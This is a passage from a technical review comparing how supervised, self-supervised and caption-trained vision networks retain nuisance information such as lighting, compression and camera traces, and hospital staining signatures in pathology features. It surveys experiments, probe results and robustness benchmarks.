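Removing the last layers of a network trained on labels can have a similar but usually smaller effect. Bordes and colleagues trained a network to predict the rotation of rendered objects and found that the position of the spotlight, a nuisance for that task, was easiest to decode three to five layers before the output. They also trained a ResNet-50 with a three-layer head on ImageNet labels and fitted a new readout at each layer. On ImageNet-C, the error was 59.0 per cent with the whole head, 58.0 per cent after removing two of its layers and 63.3 per cent after removing all three.

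So the best place to cut the network isn't obvious in advance. An alternative is to give a supervised network a projector from the start, which Bordes and colleagues report can be highly beneficial. For detection, though, Harun and colleagues found with their encoders and projectors that the less collapsed layer is not automatically better.

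## Supervised and self-supervised features compared

If self-supervised objectives encourage a model to keep detail that labels don't determine, its features should hold more information about lighting, camera and background than a classifier's do. Frozen DINOv2 features separated tissue slides from house numbers far better than the features of fine-tuned classifiers did, which seems to support this. But the objective may not explain the result, because a frozen DINOv2 differs from a tissue classifier in many other ways.

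### What else differs

DINOv2 was trained on 142 million varied images. A network trained on street signs, animals and paintings may learn to represent them differently from tissue, whatever its objective. DINOv2 also differs from a ResNet-50 in architecture and size, and self-supervised training usually alters the images more strongly than classifier training does. Researchers also take features further from the loss in a self-supervised network (before the projector) than in a classifier (directly below the class scores).

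These differences tend to occur together. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 pretrained networks, which the table groups by objective and training images.

| Networks | Objective | Training images | Largest network, millions of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Labels | ImageNet-1K | 45 |
| ViT, ConvNeXt | Labels | Mostly or only ImageNet-21K | 632 |
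| DINO, MoCo v3 | Self-supervised | ImageNet-1K | 86 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 142 million selected images | 1,100 |
| CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP | Captions | Very large web collections | 1,012 |

Only three of the networks trained on ImageNet-1K share an architecture, and these are ResNet-50s trained with labels, DINO and MoCo v3 respectively. In most other comparisons between objectives in this collection, the networks also differ in training dataset, architecture or both.

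### The same images and the same architecture

In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) trained three ResNet-50s on ImageNet with the contrastive method MoCo v2, each with a different set of image alterations, and compared them with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. For 1,000 validation images, they measured the cosine similarity between the features of each image and those of an altered copy. They also measured feature similarity for real photographs taken at different exposures, and fitted linear readouts to predict the positions of facial landmarks.

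| Training | Hue | Brightness | Blur | Rotation | Real exposure | Landmarks (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Labels | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Contrastive, all usual alterations | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Contrastive, crops and flips only | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Contrastive, colour changes and blur only | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

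With the usual alterations in training, the contrastive network was less sensitive to hue and brightness than the supervised one, the opposite of what the argument about objectives suggests. Its features also moved less, by both cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance, in all ten tests on real photographs, which varied viewpoint, lighting, exposure or blur. Under artificial blur, however, the cosine similarities were equal, and the contrastive features moved further by Mahalanobis distance (65.8 against 54.9), although blur was one of the training alterations.

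The contrastive network was more invariant to some nuisances than the supervised network, but others, such as facial landmarks, were much easier to read from its features. Its recognition accuracy was slightly lower. On CIFAR-10, readouts from its features reached 96 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the supervised features.

The three contrastive networks differ only in their augmentations, but their similarity under a change of hue ranges from 0.42 to 0.99 and their R² for landmarks from 0.17 to 0.68. The choice of augmentations evidently matters a great deal, which complicates the comparison with the supervised network. ImageNet classifiers at the time were usually trained with only crops and flips. If the supervised network was too, the fairest comparison is with the contrastive network that used only those two.

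For colour and light, that comparison supports the argument about objectives. The contrastive network responded more strongly than the supervised one to hue, brightness and real changes of exposure. It had no advantage for facial landmarks, perhaps because it could match many views by colour alone. Both networks reached 0.17 on landmarks, and random weights did slightly better.

Cosine similarity measures how much features move, not what information they retain, so Ericsson and Gouk also fitted nonlinear readouts to features of rendered scenes. For the network trained with colour changes and blur, the readouts predicted the background's colour with an R² of 0.88 but the spotlight's colour with only 0.22. For the network trained with crops and flips, the figures were 1.00 and 0.91. Strong colour changes had made the spotlight's colour hard to recover but left the background's colour largely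 readable.

Supervised training can also have the advantage over self-supervised training when both use the same architecture and images, as it did for image rotation in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues.

### Traces of compression and camera

Ramos and colleagues tested whether networks' features retain nuisances that people can hardly see. They processed images using six JPEG compression settings, three sharpening levels, three image sizes and four interpolation methods, then trained linear probes on the features to identify each setting. Probe accuracy was generally highest for networks trained on captions, some of which exceeded 80 per cent on compression, sharpening and resizing. It was generally lowest for self-supervised networks, which scored below many of the supervised ones.

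The test for camera properties used 356,459 photographs with recorded camera settings. The central 95 per cent of each picture was masked so that probes could not rely on the subject, and no photographer appeared in both the training and test sets. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11 per cent of the time. Probes on every caption-trained network identified the manufacturer with more than 20 per cent accuracy, and on some with more than 30 per cent, a level that no self-supervised network reached. The gaps were narrower than for image processing, and self-supervised networks gave the best results for some camera properties.

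Among supervised networks, the ConvNeXts tended to encode more about image processing than the ViTs, so the training objective is not the only influence. To test the role of image alterations during training, Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP network on 15 million captioned images with and without the colour jitter, greyscale conversion and blur used for DINOv2. Adding these alterations greatly reduced the accuracy of probes for image processing, but had a smaller and less consistent effect on probes for camera properties. This explanation may be incomplete, because SigLIP encodes less about JPEG compression than some other caption-trained networks, even though it was trained without such heavy alterations.

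A follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), asked why networks trained on labels keep such traces. Photographs of different subjects tend to come from different cameras and processing software, so the traces carry a little information about the label. In ImageNet, class and compression settings are weakly associated, so compression is not strictly a nuisance there.

Stojnić and colleagues varied the association between compression and class. They recompressed ImageNet with 22 different settings and assigned one to each class. A chosen percentage of each class's images received the class's setting, and the rest received a random one. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version. When compression was independent of class, linear probes identified it only slightly better than chance. As the association grew stronger, the probes more accurately identified compression,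 as well as resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, which the experiment had not manipulated.

Training on labels can make a nuisance very hard to read with a linear probe if it varies within every class, but can make it easier to read if it helps predict the label. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet images, probes for processing traces improved up to the third of five blocks and then became less accurate. When compression was strongly associated with class in the training images, the probes kept improving in the deeper blocks. The decline in the ordinary network resembles the late decline that Gabetni and colleagues found in a vision transformer.

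Adding colour jitter, greyscale conversion and blur to supervised training also greatly reduced the traces. Since these alterations reduce the traces with labels as well as captions, they probably account for part of the self-supervised networks' low scores. Another reason, according to Stojnić and colleagues, is that self-supervised training has no labels for the traces to predict. But they note that the traces can still help a network match two views of the same picture, so self-supervised networks may keep some of them.

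### Intermediate layers of large pretrained networks

Comparing only final features may miss information that one kind of network keeps in earlier layers. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) compared the layers of seven kinds of vision network in *Mysteries of the Deep*, including supervised vision transformers, MoCo v3, DINOv2, CLIP and MAE, which learns by masked reconstruction. They applied each network's final readout to the features of earlier layers and used the resulting confidence to detect unusual images.

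The last layer was usually the best single layer. A few earlier layers had lower error rates, such as layer 3 of DINOv2, but none was reliably better across networks. Averaging the confidences of several layers, always including the last, helped more. For a CLIP ViT-B/16 with ImageNet as the ordinary data, it reduced the share of unusual images wrongly accepted at the usual 95 per cent threshold from 42.3 to 30.7 per cent on average across test sets. Results varied widely between test sets, with the error falling from 57.3 to 25.5 per cent on textures but rising from 37.4 to 45.6 per cent on one set of scenes. Averaging layers gave almost no improvement for a larger CLIP network.

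Combining layers made little difference for supervised vision transformers and helped MoCo v3 and MAE moderately. Meza De la Jara and colleagues link CLIP's larger gains to how quickly its features become dissimilar as the distance between layers grows. Features in supervised networks are more alike from layer to layer, so combining the layers' confidences helps less. The contrastive objective cannot fully explain CLIP's gains, because SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder also learn from images and captions but did not gain as consistently.

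These results differ from those of Gabetni and colleagues, who found the clearest separation in the middle of the network, but the measures are also very different. A readout designed for the last layer may fit the middle layers badly, so low confidence there is a poor measure of the information they contain. The unusual images also showed new classes, scenes and textures, not familiar objects under a nuisance shift. *Mysteries of the Deep* therefore shows that layers can complement one another, but not whether CLIP's middle layers keep more information about fog or a changed camera than a classifier's do.

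### Hospital signatures in pathology networks

In pathology, for example, laboratories stain tissue differently and scan it with different machines, so a slide contains information about the hospital that made it. Pathology foundation models are large networks, usually pretrained without labels on many slides. Other researchers use their features for diagnosis.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 small patches of tissue from five medical centres and five types of cancer. For each patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbours by cosine distance and computed a robustness index:

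R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts are totals over all patches. If an average patch has 30 neighbours with its cancer type and 40 from its centre, the index is 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, so the centre influenced their neighbourhoods more strongly than the cancer type did.

Features that contained no information about cancer type or centre would score about 1 on the index, because two patches drawn at random from this collection have a 21 per cent chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre. An index of 1 is therefore not a high standard. The index compares the two influences and does not measure the strength of either.

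Linear classifiers using Phikon-v2 features identified the centre with 99.3 per cent accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0 per cent. With UNI features, the accuracies were 95.6 and 71.3 per cent. With features from an older network, pretrained with MoCo v3, they were 69.2 and 48.6 per cent, so these features made less information available to the classifiers about the cancer type as well as the centre.

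The centre signature also affected cancer classification. For misclassified breast and colon patches, de Jong and colleagues examined the neighbours that had supported the wrong class. If the centre had no influence, 20 per cent of those neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. Among the closest such neighbours in Phikon-v2, more than 95 per cent did. A nearest-neighbour classifier can therefore assign a patch to the wrong class because its staining resembles that of other patches from the same centre.

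Later studies found the same problem in more networks. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues scored 20 foundation models between 0.463 and 0.877, and that none was fully robust. Correcting both the stain in the images and the hospital differences in the features did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applied another measure to 20 networks and ranked them consistently across three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) measured how tightly the features cluster by hospital.

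Training on broader data may improve robustness. Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness, although larger datasets often come with larger networks and newer training recipes. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve foundation models with ResNets under eleven realistic changes to the images. The foundation models kept their accuracy better, but the largest were not clearly more robust than medium-sized ones.

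Hospital signatures show that features pretrained without labels can retain a great deal of nuisance information, but not that training with labels would have left less. De Jong and colleagues did not compare their ten networks with networks trained on the same slides using diagnoses as labels. In the study by Yajnik and colleagues, the ResNets differ from the foundation models in architecture as well as pretraining, so differences between them can't be attributed to pretraining alone. Stable accuracy also doesn't show that the hospital can no longer be identified from the features.

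### False alarms and nuisance directions

Sensitivity to camera changes helps a monitor that checks the camera but hinders a system that looks for something else. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph of each pair to search for the other. The networks found the matching photograph less often when all the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. One network's results fell from near-perfect to below 85 per cent.

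In industrial inspection, the same sensitivity causes false alarms. A detector learns what undamaged parts look like and flags deviations, so a change in lighting can make it flag an undamaged part. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, tried to remove such effects from the features of DINOv3, a self-supervised successor to DINOv2. They tested the method on AeBAD-S, which contains photographs of aero-engine blades taken with different backgrounds, illumination and viewpoints.

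Their detector trains a second network to predict DINOv3's features for undamaged blades. The difference between DINOv3's actual features and this prediction is the residual r, and a large residual counts as evidence of a defect. To find the nuisance directions, Cao and colleagues change the lighting or background of undamaged images and record how the features move. At each of four blocks, they keep the 16 strongest directions of movement for each kind of change, make the resulting 32 directions perpendicular and collect them in a matrix V. They then remove that part of the residual:

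r′ = r − VVᵀr

Removing nuisance directions estimated from ordinary variation in the features raised the AUROC for detecting damaged blades from 86.7 to 90.5 per cent. Estimating the directions from the matched pairs of original and altered images described above raised it to 91.0 per cent. On two benchmarks with controlled photography, the full method gained only 0.7 percentage points.

The nuisance and the defects shared directions. V covers only 32 of 768 dimensions (4.2 per cent), but on AeBAD-S it contained 42 per cent of the squared residual of both damaged and undamaged areas, and 58 per cent of the squared difference between their average residuals. Removing V therefore also discards evidence of defects.

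The method can still work because it removes similar proportions of the damaged and undamaged residuals. Suppose an undamaged blade has a squared residual of 10 and a damaged one 20, with 40 per cent of each inside V. New lighting adds 12 to the undamaged blade's squared residual, all of it inside V, which raises it to 22, above the damaged blade's 20. After the removal, the undamaged blade has 6 and the damaged one 12, so the damaged blade scores higher again. On AeBAD-S, the removal changed the ratio between damaged and undamaged residuals by only about 5 per cent.

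Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight pretrained vision transformers of similar size. The table gives the AUROC on AeBAD-S before and after removing the nuisance directions.

| Network | Pretraining | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | Labels | 55.2 | 73.6 |
| DeiT | Labels | 57.8 | 67.6 |
| BEiTv2 | Masked prediction | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| CLIP | Captions | 72.5 | 82.2 |
| DINO | Self-distillation | 80.0 | 80.3 |
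| DINOv2 | Self-distillation and masked prediction | 63.0 | 83.1 |
| DINOv2 with registers | Self-distillation and masked prediction | 85.1 | 91.2 |
| DINOv3 | Self-distillation and masked prediction | 86.7 | 91.0 |

The supervised networks did worst before the removal and gained a lot from it, which suggests that nuisances disturbed them considerably. But the largest gain came from DINOv2 without registers, which are extra vectors that the network processes alongside the image. Before the removal, the two versions of DINOv2 were 22 points apart, about the same gap as between DeiT and DINO. A change within one family of objectives can therefore matter as much as a change from labels to self-supervision. The gain also measures nuisance information only indirectly, because it depends on how strongly the nuisance interferes with finding defects.

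### What fine-tuning on labels changes

Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning DINOv2 on narrow datasets made other domains harder to detect by distance. The fine-tuned features may still contain the information that distinguishes those domains.

The compression experiments suggest that the effect of fine-tuning depends on how the nuisance relates to the new labels. If every hospital supplies slides of every cancer, training on diagnoses should weaken features that reveal the hospital. If one hospital supplies most of the lung cancers, its stain helps predict the diagnosis, and training may strengthen those features. If all the slides come from one hospital, the labels don't directly favor either change. Stojnić and colleagues trained their networks from random weights, so they did not test whether a pretrained network behaves the same way. A simple test would be to probe for the scanner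 before and after fine-tuning on diagnoses.

Fine-tuning can also target the hospital signature directly. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) took this approach with ten networks and evaluated them on PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. A later study, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), raised the robustness index of every network by between 0.048 and 0.366, and the fine-tuned networks' scores tended towards 0.9. The classes became slightly less distinct in one dataset, but the loss was small compared with the gain in robustness. A contrastive objective can thus reduce a nuisance that pretraining without labels left in place.

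### How much belongs to the objective

The training objective probably has a limited effect, and the direction of that effect depends on the nuisance. The best evidence that contrastive training preserves more nuisance information is that the contrastive network trained with crops and flips responds more strongly to colour and exposure than the supervised network, provided that the supervised network was trained with similar alterations. The order reverses with the alterations practitioners normally use. Self-supervised networks usually reveal less about compression and sharpening than supervised ones, so self-supervised features do not keep more nuisance information as a general rule.

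DINOv2's success at recognising images from other domains cannot be attributed to its objective alone, because its training data was also broad and no comparison here separates the two effects. One could separate them by training the same architecture four times, with and without labels on each of two datasets, a broad image collection and tissue slides alone, using the same alterations throughout. If the network trained without labels on tissue alone still placed house numbers far from the slides, the objective would explain much of the success. If only the two broadly trained networks did so, the data would explain most of it.
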